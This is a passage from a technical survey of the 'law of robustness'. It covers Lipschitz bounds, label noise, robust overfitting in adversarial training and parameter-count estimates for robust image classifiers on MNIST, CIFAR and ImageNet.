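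Depth enlarges the first term, but this hardly matters in a network that is much wider than L³. Under the older LeCun initialisation, the whole bound is multiplied by (1/√2)^(L−2), which is 1/16 for ten layers. The slope shrinks with depth because the ReLU discards about half of the squared signal in each layer, and LeCun initialisation lacks the larger weights that He initialisation uses to compensate. At the start of training, the outputs shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of output to slope, which determines a certified radius, does not improve.

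A larger upper bound also does not prove that a network is less robust. Since the bounds contain neither n nor the noise level, they describe the effect of the starting weights, not how much robustness is lost by fitting noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues also study two-layer networks early in training outside the lazy regime, and again find that the upper bounds fall as width grows.

### Measured slopes in image networks

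Two studies from 2023 measured slopes in networks trained in the ordinary way. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman trained two families of image networks on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 20% of the training labels. The first family consisted of plain five-layer convolutional networks. The second consisted of versions of ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, without its usual normalisation layers. The researchers varied the width of the networks and measured the root-mean-square length of the gradient at the training inputs.

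In both families this average slope rose with width until the network could just fit all the training labels, then fell. Test error followed the same double-descent pattern. Results were similar for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 without added noise and for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The slope also peaked at the same width when Gamba and colleagues measured it on test images and on random noise, so the trend is not limited to the training inputs.

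The next table uses their parameter counts. Its last column shows how much the slope would fall between the peak and the largest network if the slope were proportional to √(1/p).

| Gamba and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise | Parameters where the fit becomes perfect | Largest network | Largest network as a share of nd | Fall implied by √(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 76,000 | 1.56 million | 1% | 4.5-fold |
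| ResNet18 | about 69,000 | 11.2 million | 7% | 13-fold |

Both families reach a perfect fit at about 1.5 parameters per training picture. Under the law, the steepest fits should occur here, because its lower bound is largest at the smallest p that allows a fit. Gamba and colleagues report the shape of the decline but do not fit a rate to it.

They explain the decline partly through the weights. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix θ₁. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to that product. The gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖θ₁‖·‖g‖, while the gradient with respect to θ₁ has length ‖g‖·‖x‖. It follows that

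‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖θ₁‖/‖x‖)·‖gradient of f with respect to θ₁‖.

If small changes to a network's weights hardly change its output, small changes to its input also have little effect, provided that θ₁ is not too large. For squared error, the average squared response to the weights at a perfect fit equals the total curvature of the training error, summed over all directions. Gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature in any direction exceeds 2 divided by the step size, which tends to exclude the most sensitive solutions. In the experiments, curvature peaked where the fit became perfect and then fell. Larger networks needed fewer passes through the data to fit it, and most of their layers ended up closer to their starting weights, relative to the size of those weights. The link to curvature is only a partial explanation, because the step size does not limit the total curvature.

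Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimate the Lipschitz constant from below and above. Their lower estimate is the greatest gradient length at any training input, and their upper estimate is the product of the layers' norms. On a problem with two input variables and three classes, the estimates were 136 and 389. A search over a million points found a steepest slope of 144, close to the lower estimate. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes the upper one almost uninformative. To check the lower estimate on ImageNet, they mixed the 1,000 images with the longest gradients for a ResNet18. The gradients at the mixtures were longer by less than a factor of two, though the network may be steeper far from any image.

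In fully connected networks trained on a small set of digit-like signals, the lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training at a width of 256 and still grew 40-fold at a width of 65,536. Even in a very wide network, the constant at initialisation is therefore a poor guide to its value after training, so bounds based mainly on initialisation are of limited use.

For convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, both estimates rose with width until the network could fit the training data and then fell. Khromov and Singh found the same pattern with squared error, which matters because with cross-entropy a change in slope may only reflect a change in the scale of the scores.

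Another experiment varied the share of shuffled CIFAR-10 labels from 0% to 100%. At a fixed width, the lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could fit them, and then fell. A network too small to memorise random labels does best by giving nearly the same output everywhere, which makes it very smooth. With more noise, the turning point moved to larger networks. Among networks that could fit fully random labels, those with far more parameters fitted them with smoother functions.

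The rising part agrees with the law, whose lower bound for interpolating networks grows with the noise level. The law does not apply to the falling part, because the networks there no longer fit the noise.

### The rate of the decline

These measurements show that larger networks become smoother once they can fit the data, but they don't show that the slope falls as √(1/p). Evidence for that rate comes from two-layer models. It appears in Dohmatob's lower bound for tangent-kernel models and in the upper bound of Bombari and colleagues for even activations when k is at least n. The slope of the two-layer networks that Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj trained also fell at roughly this rate.

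Measurements from 2026 agree on the direction but not the rate. The slopes in Shmalo's two-layer experiments fell much more slowly with width, and the stability that von Berg and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 levelled off.

A different rate would not contradict the law, which is only a lower bound. The law bounds the steepest slope over the whole input region, but Gamba and colleagues averaged the slope over inputs, and Khromov and Singh's lower estimate covers only the training inputs. A direct test would train networks with squared error, stop each one at the same margin below the noise level, search the whole input region for the steepest slope, and vary p from about n to nd. For CIFAR-10 at full resolution, this would require networks with up to about 154 million parameters.

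## Label noise and robust test error

The law of robustness relates a network's training error to its Lipschitz constant. For a classifier in use, the robust test error (1 minus the robust test accuracy) matters more than either. Bubeck and Sellke think a small robust test error should imply a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, but they call the interplay of the three "a fantastic open problem".

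Fitting the training labels with a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee low robust test error. The tents described earlier fit every training label with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, but they output zero on nearly all new inputs. If the classifier answers "cat" when the output is zero, and half of the new inputs are dogs, its robust test error is at least about 50%.

A function can also have a large training error and a small robust test error. Suppose the cats and the dogs form two clusters a distance of 1 apart, and an annotator has flipped 10% of the labels. A function that equals 0.8 on all cats and −0.8 on all dogs, and changes evenly in between, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.6 and a training error of about 0.36, which is the noise level. Its robust test error against the correct labels is zero for all changes to the input shorter than 1/2.

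If no allowed change to the input is longer than ρ, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L moves by at most Lρ. The root-mean-square error on new data under the worst changes is therefore at most the ordinary root-mean-square test error plus Lρ, so a smooth function that predicts well is also robust. The tents fail because their zero training error doesn't guarantee a low test error.

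### Matching random signs

Bubeck and Sellke also state their result as a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between training error and error on new data. It uses the Rademacher complexity of a class F of functions,

Rad(F) = (1/n) · E[ largest value of |s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ)| over all f in F ],

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss and E averages over the signs and the inputs. If the functions take values between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 1, and it equals 1 for a class that can fit every pattern of signs. A single function cannot adapt to the signs, so its sum is at most of order √n and its complexity at most of order 1/√n. A class that matches random signs well can match label noise equally well, so its training error may be far below its test error.

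For N functions with values between −1 and 1, the standard bound on the complexity is of order √(log N/n). Bubeck and Sellke show that if the functions also have Lipschitz constants of at most L, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c, the complexity is at most of order

max( 1/√n, L·√(c·log N/(nd)) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the same expression plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n) bounds the gap between training and test loss for all N functions at once. This bound holds for any bounded loss that changes no faster than the prediction.

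In the second term, smoothness offsets size. By isoperimetry, a smooth function typically stays within about L√(c/d) of its mean, so its values vary too little to follow the signs closely. The best of N functions follows them better than a typical one by a factor of only about √(log N). Halving L therefore offsets a fourfold increase in log N. With 10,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions and log N = 100,000, the standard bound is about 3.2, which is useless because the complexity never exceeds 1. For L = 2 and c = 1, the new bound is about 0.06, ignoring constants.

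The law of robustness follows from this bound because a function whose training error is ε below the noise level has a gap of at least about ε between its training and test errors. The gap can be that large only if L is at least of order ε√(nd/(c·log N)), where log N is of order p. The bound also applies to functions that do not fit the noise, and it guarantees that the training error is close to the test error for a smooth function from a small class. It gives no useful guarantee for the tents, because they have about nd parameters and the bound is then of order 1.

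### How a wrong label endangers its neighbours

When a classifier has fitted wrong labels, it is easy to find some of the places where its output changes sharply, which a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant does not identify. Suppose a training photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the classifier has fitted that label. An adversary can then cause an error on any cat photograph within distance ρ of the training photograph by changing it into that photograph. The robust test error is therefore at least the fraction of new inputs within ρ of such a training example, whatever the classifier does elsewhere.

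Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose K balls of radius ρ together contain a share a of all inputs. Each ball contains a share of at least b/K, all from one class, and an annotator flips each label with probability η. If

n ≥ (K/(ηb))·log(K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust test error of at least a for changes of length up to 2ρ. The proof is short. A given ball contains no mislabelled example with probability at most (1 − ηb/K)ⁿ, which is at most δ/K for this n. By the union bound, all K balls contain one with probability at least 1 − δ, and any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart.

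For example, let 100 balls each contain 1% of the inputs, and let 1% of the labels be wrong. With δ = 0.01, about 92,000 examples are enough for an adversary to change the answer on every new input. The ordinary test error may still be zero, because the classifier only has to be wrong at the mislabelled training points.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the condition that each ball contain a single class. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the inputs, and let K be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

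n ≥ (8K/(μη))·log(2K/δ),

every classifier that fits the two-class training labels has a robust test error of at least μ/4 for changes up to ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 1/4 is easy to account for. One class makes up at least half of the inputs in the region. Balls that each contain a share below μ/(4K) of that class contain less than μ/4 together, so the other balls contain at least μ/4. With this many examples, each of those almost certainly includes a mislabelled one.

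The required sample can be enormous. Covering all possible MNIST images for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2 takes 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, and Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate of the sample is 10⁷⁸⁴. Yet label noise visibly harms robustness with 50,000 training images. Assuming that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface does not resolve the discrepancy. Paleka and Sanyal calculated from the measured trade-off between noise rate and attack size on CIFAR-10 that the surface would need fewer than two dimensions, which is unrealistic.

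Without further assumptions, however, the theorem cannot be much improved. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, Paleka and Sanyal construct a classifier that fits 1.01^d noisy labels, about 2 × 10¹³ when d = 3,072, and is still robust to changes shorter than 1/4 on almost all new inputs. The mislabelled examples are so far from everything else that the classifier can be wrong in a small neighbourhood of each without making other inputs vulnerable. It has to store those examples, which takes about d numbers each, but the theorem does not limit the size of the classifier.

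Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that once n exceeds 1/η times some polynomial in d and the number of neurons, every two-layer network that fits the labels has a robust test error above a fixed constant. The law of robustness does not imply this, because small perturbations of typical inputs may not reach the steep places it guarantees.

Where the data is dense, far fewer examples are enough to guarantee a minimum robust test error. Suppose 10% of inputs fall in a region that one ball covers, and 10% of labels are wrong. With δ = 0.01, about 4,200 examples guarantee a robust test error of at least 2.5%.

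### Why networks are more fragile than the theorems require

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on an artificial problem. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a four-layer network on these examples and attacked it with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel. When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its error stayed low even under attack. When the pixel noise had variance 1, the network fitted every label, and over a range of flip rates its error under attack rose steeply while its ordinary test error stayed near zero. On the full MNIST set, error under attack also grew much faster with the label noise rate than ordinary test error did.

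Their theorem does not explain the result at variance 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 64/255 in about 86% of their pixels, so the adversary cannot turn one into the other. When Sanyal and colleagues plotted the activity of the network's last hidden layer, however, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples, so the network had brought together inputs that are far apart as images.

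A small example by Paleka and Sanyal shows how the choice of classifier can increase the robust test error caused by label noise. All inputs lie on a line in the plane, and there are about 1/η of them, so only a few labels are wrong. One kind of classifier changes its answer only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point, and its robust test error is of order ρ. Another kind can use only T-shaped regions, with the foot of the T on the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Every input below the bar is then a small perturbation away from a wrong answer, so the robust test error is above a fixed constant. Paleka and Sanyal use the example to illustrate what networks may do away from the data, not as an established explanation.

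In regression, too, a model that fits noise can predict well on ordinary test data and still be very vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Benign overfitting*, as defined in the first section, concerns only the ordinary test error. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that when overfitting is benign in this sense, the error under attack can grow without limit even if the true function is smooth, and attributes the growth to the fitted noise.

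### Errors at random and errors by people

These theorems assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal prove that such random errors cause at least half as much robust test error as label errors placed by an adversary, provided that the allowed changes to the test inputs are twice as long and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Human labeling errors can do less harm than random ones, because people tend to mislabel unusual examples. Suppose half of all inputs belong to a few common types and the other half to many rare types. Some random errors fall on common types, where each can make many new inputs vulnerable to attack. If all the errors fall on rare types, each affects only the few inputs of that type. Paleka and Sanyal show that, with a suitable sample size, some classifier then fits every label with a robust test error close to zero, even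 though the share of wrong labels is the same.

They compared human and random labelling errors on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that three people had relabelled by majority vote. About 9% of the new CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the new CIFAR-100 labels differ from the originals. A ResNet34 that fitted the human labels was more robust than one that fitted random errors at the same rate. On CIFAR-10 it was almost as robust as a network trained on the original labels. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images were also less typical than average, measured by how much a network's loss on an image rises when that image is left out of training.

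The law of robustness gives nearly the same lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of an interpolating network in these cases, although the robust test errors may differ greatly. In a two-class problem with labels of ±1, flipping 9% of all labels gives σ² ≈ 0.33, while flipping 18% in one half of the data and none in the other gives σ² ≈ 0.30. The resulting bounds differ by only about 5%.

### Stopping before the noise

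Training can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping when the training error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) as experimental confirmation. The paper studies adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. The search usually takes small steps that raise the loss, and cuts the change back to the allowed size after each step.

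In ordinary training, the test error usually keeps falling as training continues. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training the robust test error falls and then rises, an effect they named robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, it fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. The table gives the lowest and final robust test error, in per cent, under their attack. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

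| Rice and colleagues: test set | ℓ∞ changes, lowest | ℓ∞ changes, final | Euclidean changes, lowest | Euclidean changes, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The perturbation limits were 8/255 and 128/255, except on ImageNet, where they were 4/255 and 76/255. The lowest error figures are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the point in training at which to report them.

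Early stopping alone matched the gains from several years of improved methods. TRADES, a more elaborate form of adversarial training, had a reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.2% for plain adversarial training stopped at the right time. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Changing the size of the network did not eliminate robust overfitting, and neither penalizing the weights nor altering the training images improved significantly on early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

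This is good evidence for early stopping but only indirect evidence for the law of robustness. Rice and colleagues measured neither Lipschitz constants nor noise levels, so their curves do not show that robustness began to fall when the network started to fit noise. Sanyal and colleagues' artificial problem is closer to the law's setting because they added the noise themselves by flipping labels. After 20 training steps, their network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, when it had fitted both.

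Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. Ordinary training fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But 15% of 60,000 images is 9,000, and about 8,100 of those would have had wrong labels if each of the ten digits was equally likely to be assigned. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted about seven in eight of the wrong labels.

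Not fitting unusual training examples also hurts test accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks misclassified some rare but correctly labelled training images, and also misclassified similar test images. As they raised the Euclidean limit on perturbations in training from 0 to 0.25 and then to 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy on unchanged test images fell from 95.25% to 92.77% and then to 81.62%.

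Later theory shows that fitting adversarial training data almost perfectly does not by itself rule out good robust test error. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct overparameterised classifiers with arbitrarily small adversarial training error and good robust test error. The construction requires well-separated classes, data of sufficient quality and a limit on the size of the adversarial perturbations. The paper proves that such networks exist but does not show that training finds them.

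### Robust classifiers that are too complex to represent

Even with perfect labels, a network large enough to be robust on its training set may be much too small to be robust on new data. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) considers two classes separated by at least 2γ. A ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify n training examples correctly under all changes shorter than γ/2, which matches the count in the law of robustness.

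A smooth classifier that is robust on all inputs exists as well. Let A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible cat and B(x) the distance to the nearest possible dog. The function

f(x) = (B(x) − A(x)) / (A(x) + B(x))

equals 1 on cats and −1 on dogs. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/γ, and no change shorter than γ flips its answer. But Li and colleagues prove that a network may need a number of parameters exponential in d to achieve a low robust test error, even if a flat plane separates the two classes and the allowed changes are arbitrarily small.

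The exponential lower bound comes from the 2^(d−1) points in the unit cube whose last coordinate is 1/2 and whose other coordinates are all 0 or 1. Each point gets an arbitrary label, "cat" or "dog", and then the cats move up and the dogs move down by a tiny distance s. The plane at height 1/2 separates the shifted points. But an adversary who can move an input by s can push each point back to its original position, so a robust classifier must give the right label there too. A network that can solve every problem of this kind must therefore be able to produce all possible labellings of the 2^(d−1) original points. Since the VC dimension of a ReLU network with p weights is at most of order p², up to logarithms, p must be at least of order 2^((d−1)/2). For d = 100 that is about 8 × 10¹⁴, whereas nd is a million for 10,000 examples.

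If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues show that a number of parameters exponential in k is enough and can be necessary. The constant in the exponent is unknown, and it greatly affects that number. For k = 40, 2^k is about a trillion, while e^(k/10) is about 55.

Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than poor training algorithms, explains why robust test accuracy is so much lower than robust training accuracy. Their theorem shows that this is possible, but it concerns the worst case. In the construction above, the labels of different points are unrelated, so seeing 10,000 of them does not help a learner predict the rest. Extra parameters would not help without exponentially more data. The labels of cat and dog images presumably follow a more regular rule. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive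 Ability* (2025) gives a less extreme account, in which networks fit simple features first and neglect robust ones that are harder to fit.

### How many examples robustness takes

A robust rule may be simple to represent and still take more data to learn. Suppose each of an input's 10,000 coordinates has mean +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, and all labels are correct. The sign of the coordinates' sum identifies the class almost without error, even if an adversary shifts every coordinate by 0.5.

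A learner who does not know this rule can flip the sign of the dog inputs in the training set, average all the inputs, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With a single training example, this classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs, because the errors in its weights mostly cancel. But the adversary can push each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which makes the errors add up. The average weight is 1, but the average absolute weight is about 4.1, so shifts of 0.5 flip nearly every answer. With 25 examples, the average absolute weight falls to about 1.2 and the classifier is robust.

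Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained neural networks on nested subsets of image datasets and recorded the best result over several model sizes and attack strengths used in training. To reach any given test accuracy, robust classification needed significantly more examples than ordinary classification.

Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust test error into the ordinary error and a term for how often small changes to the input alter the model's answer. Measuring the second term does not require labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled images. Their method improved robust test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

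### From the law to the robust generalisation gap

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses Bubeck and Sellke's open problem. It studies squared error with labels between −1 and 1, and all functions with values in that range and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The robust error of a function on an example is its largest squared error within distance ρ of the input. The paper defines the robust generalisation gap as the expected robust error on new data minus the average robust error on the training data.

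By the inequality from the start of this section, applied to the training set, the robust training error is at most (√T + Lρ)², where T is the ordinary training error. The robust error on new data is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. The gap is therefore at least

σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

With 10% of labels flipped, σ² is 0.36. For changes up to 0.1, the robust test error of an interpolating function with L = 2 then exceeds its robust training error by at least 0.32. The robust training error is therefore misleadingly low, but the function is not necessarily fragile, because noise in the test labels alone adds 0.36 to the test error of every predictor, including the average label g.

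More and colleagues turn the gap into a bound on L by comparing Rademacher complexities. For each function f, let f⁺(x) and f⁻(x) be its highest and lowest values within distance ρ of x. Both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the robust error of f is the larger of their two squared errors. The complexity of the robust errors is therefore at most eight times that of the Lipschitz functions. More and colleagues conclude that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same rate that Wu and colleagues found for the ordinary error. The argument works only when the gap is positive, which requires Lρ to be below σ − √T.

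A second result covers only functions whose mean squared robust loss on new data is at most r. It assumes at least three dimensions and a closed, bounded, connected input region. For a region of diameter 1 and a fit to ε below the noise level, the lower bound on L is of order

Δ / ( ρ√(σ² − ε) + n^(−1/d) + ρ√Δ ),

where Δ is ε minus terms of order n^(−1/d), √(r/n) and √(log(1/δ)/n), and must be positive. More and colleagues emphasise that the order of this bound, unlike the first, depends on ρ and r.

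The dependence on ρ is a weakness of the method, not a property of the functions. The premise is a low ordinary training error, which does not involve ρ. Any function that meets the condition on r for some ρ also meets it for ρ = 0, so the higher bound at ρ = 0 applies to the same functions. The dependence on r is minor, since r is at most 16 and √(r/n) shrinks faster than n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions.

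Neither result involves the number of parameters, and More and colleagues say that including it would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Their comparison can be combined with Bubeck and Sellke's bound. A class of N functions has only N functions f⁺ and N functions f⁻, so under isoperimetry the robust generalisation gap is again at most of order L√(c·log N/(nd)), apart from terms that shrink as 1/√n. If a smooth model has far fewer than nd parameters, its robust training error is therefore close to its robust test error, but it cannot fit the training data below the noise level. With about nd parameters, a smooth model can fit the noise, and the bound no longer limits the robust test error.

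## What the bound says about image classifiers and language models

Bubeck and Sellke compared nd with the sizes of networks trained to resist adversarial examples. They call the comparison "highly speculative", because it rests on guesses about the effective dimension of images and the noise in their labels.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke take their MNIST figures from Madry and colleagues (2018), who used adversarial training on networks of increasing size. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images, and Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension d between 15 and 150, so the product nd is between 0.9 and 9 million. They conclude that nd is a far better predictor of the required size than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

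That holds for the network with 3 million parameters but not for the jump. The jump occurs at 200,000 parameters, which is 3.3 times the classical count of 60,000 but only about 22% of the lowest estimate of nd. It may also have little to do with noise. A network that gives the same answer for every digit has a robust test accuracy of about 10%, so the jump marks the size at which adversarial training starts to work.

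For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke set n to 14 million images, each with about 200,000 coordinates. They guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000, and estimate that a robust network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had between 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters at the time, so they suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

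This conclusion depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measured value of about 40 for ImageNet, which makes nd only about 560 million, and people had already trained models with that many parameters. The conclusion also depends on the number of images, and most robustness studies use the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images.

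| Dataset | n | nd at a low estimate of d | nd at a high estimate of d | nd with d = all coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 9 × 10⁵ (d = 15) | 9 × 10⁶ (d = 150) | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| ImageNet, full | 14 million | 5.6 × 10⁸ (d = 40) | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ (d = 2,000) | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 5.1 × 10⁷ (d = 40) | 2.6 × 10⁹ (d = 2,000) | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

The 1-Lipschitz ImageNet network of Hu and colleagues has 2 billion parameters, about 40 times the low estimate of nd for the 1,000-class version and slightly below the high estimate. It certified only 41.2% of test images even at a small radius. If d is 40, having more than nd parameters was clearly not enough for high certified accuracy, but if d is 2,000, the network may still be slightly too small. The estimates of d are too uncertain to tell which is the case.

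### How smooth the network has to be

The count of nd parameters is for a Lipschitz constant of about 1 on images scaled to a typical length of 1. Such a network resists changes about as long as the images themselves, while most robustness tests allow much smaller changes. To certify a radius r at every training image from the global slope, a network that interpolates labels of ±1 needs a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. By the formula √(nd/p), it then needs about

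p = nd·r²

parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Suppose an adversary may change each coordinate of an image by up to s, and the image's root-mean-square brightness is b. If d here is the number of coordinates, the longest allowed change has Euclidean length √d·s and the image has length √d·b, so their ratio r is s/b. Madry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, where b is about 0.33. This gives r ≈ 0.9, and the required number of parameters stays close to nd.

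The usual limits for colour photographs allow the adversary far smaller changes. With b at about 0.5, a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 gives r ≈ 0.063 and reduces the requirement by a factor of about 250, from 154 million parameters to about 600,000. A limit of 4/255 on ImageNet gives r ≈ 0.031 and a factor of about 1,000. Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet then falls from 10¹⁰–10¹¹ to 10⁷–10⁸ parameters, no more than networks already had in 2021. At the perturbation sizes in common use, the law therefore gives little reason to think that ImageNet networks lacked robustness because they had too few parameters.

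This calculation applies the Euclidean law to an ℓ∞ adversary, one of the mismatches that Bubeck and Sellke point out. A Euclidean certificate of radius r covers every allowed ℓ∞ change, but also many changes that the adversary cannot make. A network could resist the ℓ∞ changes without the certificate, and perhaps with fewer parameters.

### What counts as noise in image labels

Another mismatch is that Madry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images, whereas the law starts from the training error. To connect the two, one has to know the noise level and whether the networks' training error was below it.

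Bubeck and Sellke tentatively take the noise level to be the test error of reasonably good models, which is a couple of per cent on MNIST. But test error also includes correctly labelled images that the model gets wrong. It is therefore an upper limit on the rate of random label errors, provided that the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. The best available model gives the tightest limit.

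The best published accuracies of ordinary networks are 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet (Bunzel 2026, *VanillaBench*). Unpredictable label errors can therefore affect at most about 0.5%, 4% and 9% of the images. The 3.3% rate that Wu and colleagues cite for the most-used datasets counts all wrong labels, including those that follow a pattern. If annotators always call a certain kind of wolf a dog, a network can learn that rule, so these labels don't add to the noise level.

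Real label noise in these benchmarks seems to be low, at least on CIFAR-10, which weakens the law in two ways. First, for an interpolating network, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is proportional to σ. With 0.5% of two-class labels flipped, σ is about 0.14, so the bound is about a seventh of its value for coin-toss labels. Second, when noise is low, the law applies only if the training error is very small.

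### The size of the constants

Peter's version of the theorem has explicit constants, so one can test whether it applies to these datasets. It requires

nε² ≥ 4,096·log(16/δ).

With a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 23,600. The table gives the smallest training set for which the theorem holds in a two-class problem with labels of ±1. It assumes the most favourable case, in which the network interpolates the training data and ε = σ².

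| Share of labels flipped | Largest possible ε | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.020 | 60 million |
| 2% | 0.078 | 3.8 million |
| 3.3% | 0.128 | 1.5 million |
| 10% | 0.36 | 180,000 |
| 50% (coin toss) | 1 | 23,600 |

MNIST, with 60,000 images, has enough for the bound to apply only if about a fifth of its labels are wrong. The 1,000-class version of ImageNet has too few at a label error rate of 3.3%. The full ImageNet has enough at 2%, but the bound on the slope is then too weak to matter, because any function that fits labels of both signs on inputs of length 1 has a slope of at least 1. Even with all 200,000 coordinates as d, one parameter per image, and c, W and J all equal to 1, the factor of ε/512 reduces the bound to about 0.03. With 100 million parameters, it is about 0.01.

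The journal version by Bubeck and Sellke, which replaces ε with ε/σ, does not help here. It does not specify its constants, and it adds the condition that d be at least C₁·cL²σ²/ε². Their proof needs C₁ to be at least 256. For an interpolating fit with L = 1, c = 1 and 2% of labels flipped, d must then exceed about 3,300, but an MNIST image has only 784 coordinates.

Better proofs might reduce these constants considerably, and the constructions with tents and projected bumps show that the rate is correct for random inputs. For MNIST or ImageNet, though, the law currently describes only scaling and can't be used to determine how steep a given network must be.

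### Adversarial training at larger scale

If networks in practice lack robustness because they have too few parameters relative to nd, larger networks should be more robust, and a network of fixed size should find it harder to fit a larger training set smoothly. Experiments support the first prediction, with qualifications, but do not support the second.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the result of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained eight networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images from generative models. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. Writing p for the number of parameters and n for the number of images, they fitted the loss under attack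 with the formula

loss = E + A/p^α + B/n^β,

where E is the part that no increase in size or data removes. They adjusted E and B for the quality of the artificial images.

For a given amount of computation, the formula gives the best combination of network size and amount of data. Both should grow roughly as the square root of the computation when the artificial images are good, but more of the computation should go into the network when the images are poor.

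By this standard, the best earlier network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. Its robust accuracy was 70.7% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. Their best network, with somewhat fewer than 400 million parameters, reached 73.7%. It trained on about 300 million distinct artificial images, so it had little more than one parameter per image, and its parameter count was less than 1/2,000 of nd when d is the number of coordinates in an image.

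This does not contradict the law, which applies only to networks that fit random errors in the labels. A network with about one parameter per image is much less able to fit them. The result does show that p/(nd) is a poor guide to robust test accuracy. Extra data lowered this ratio while robustness rose, as expected if robust rules take many examples to learn.

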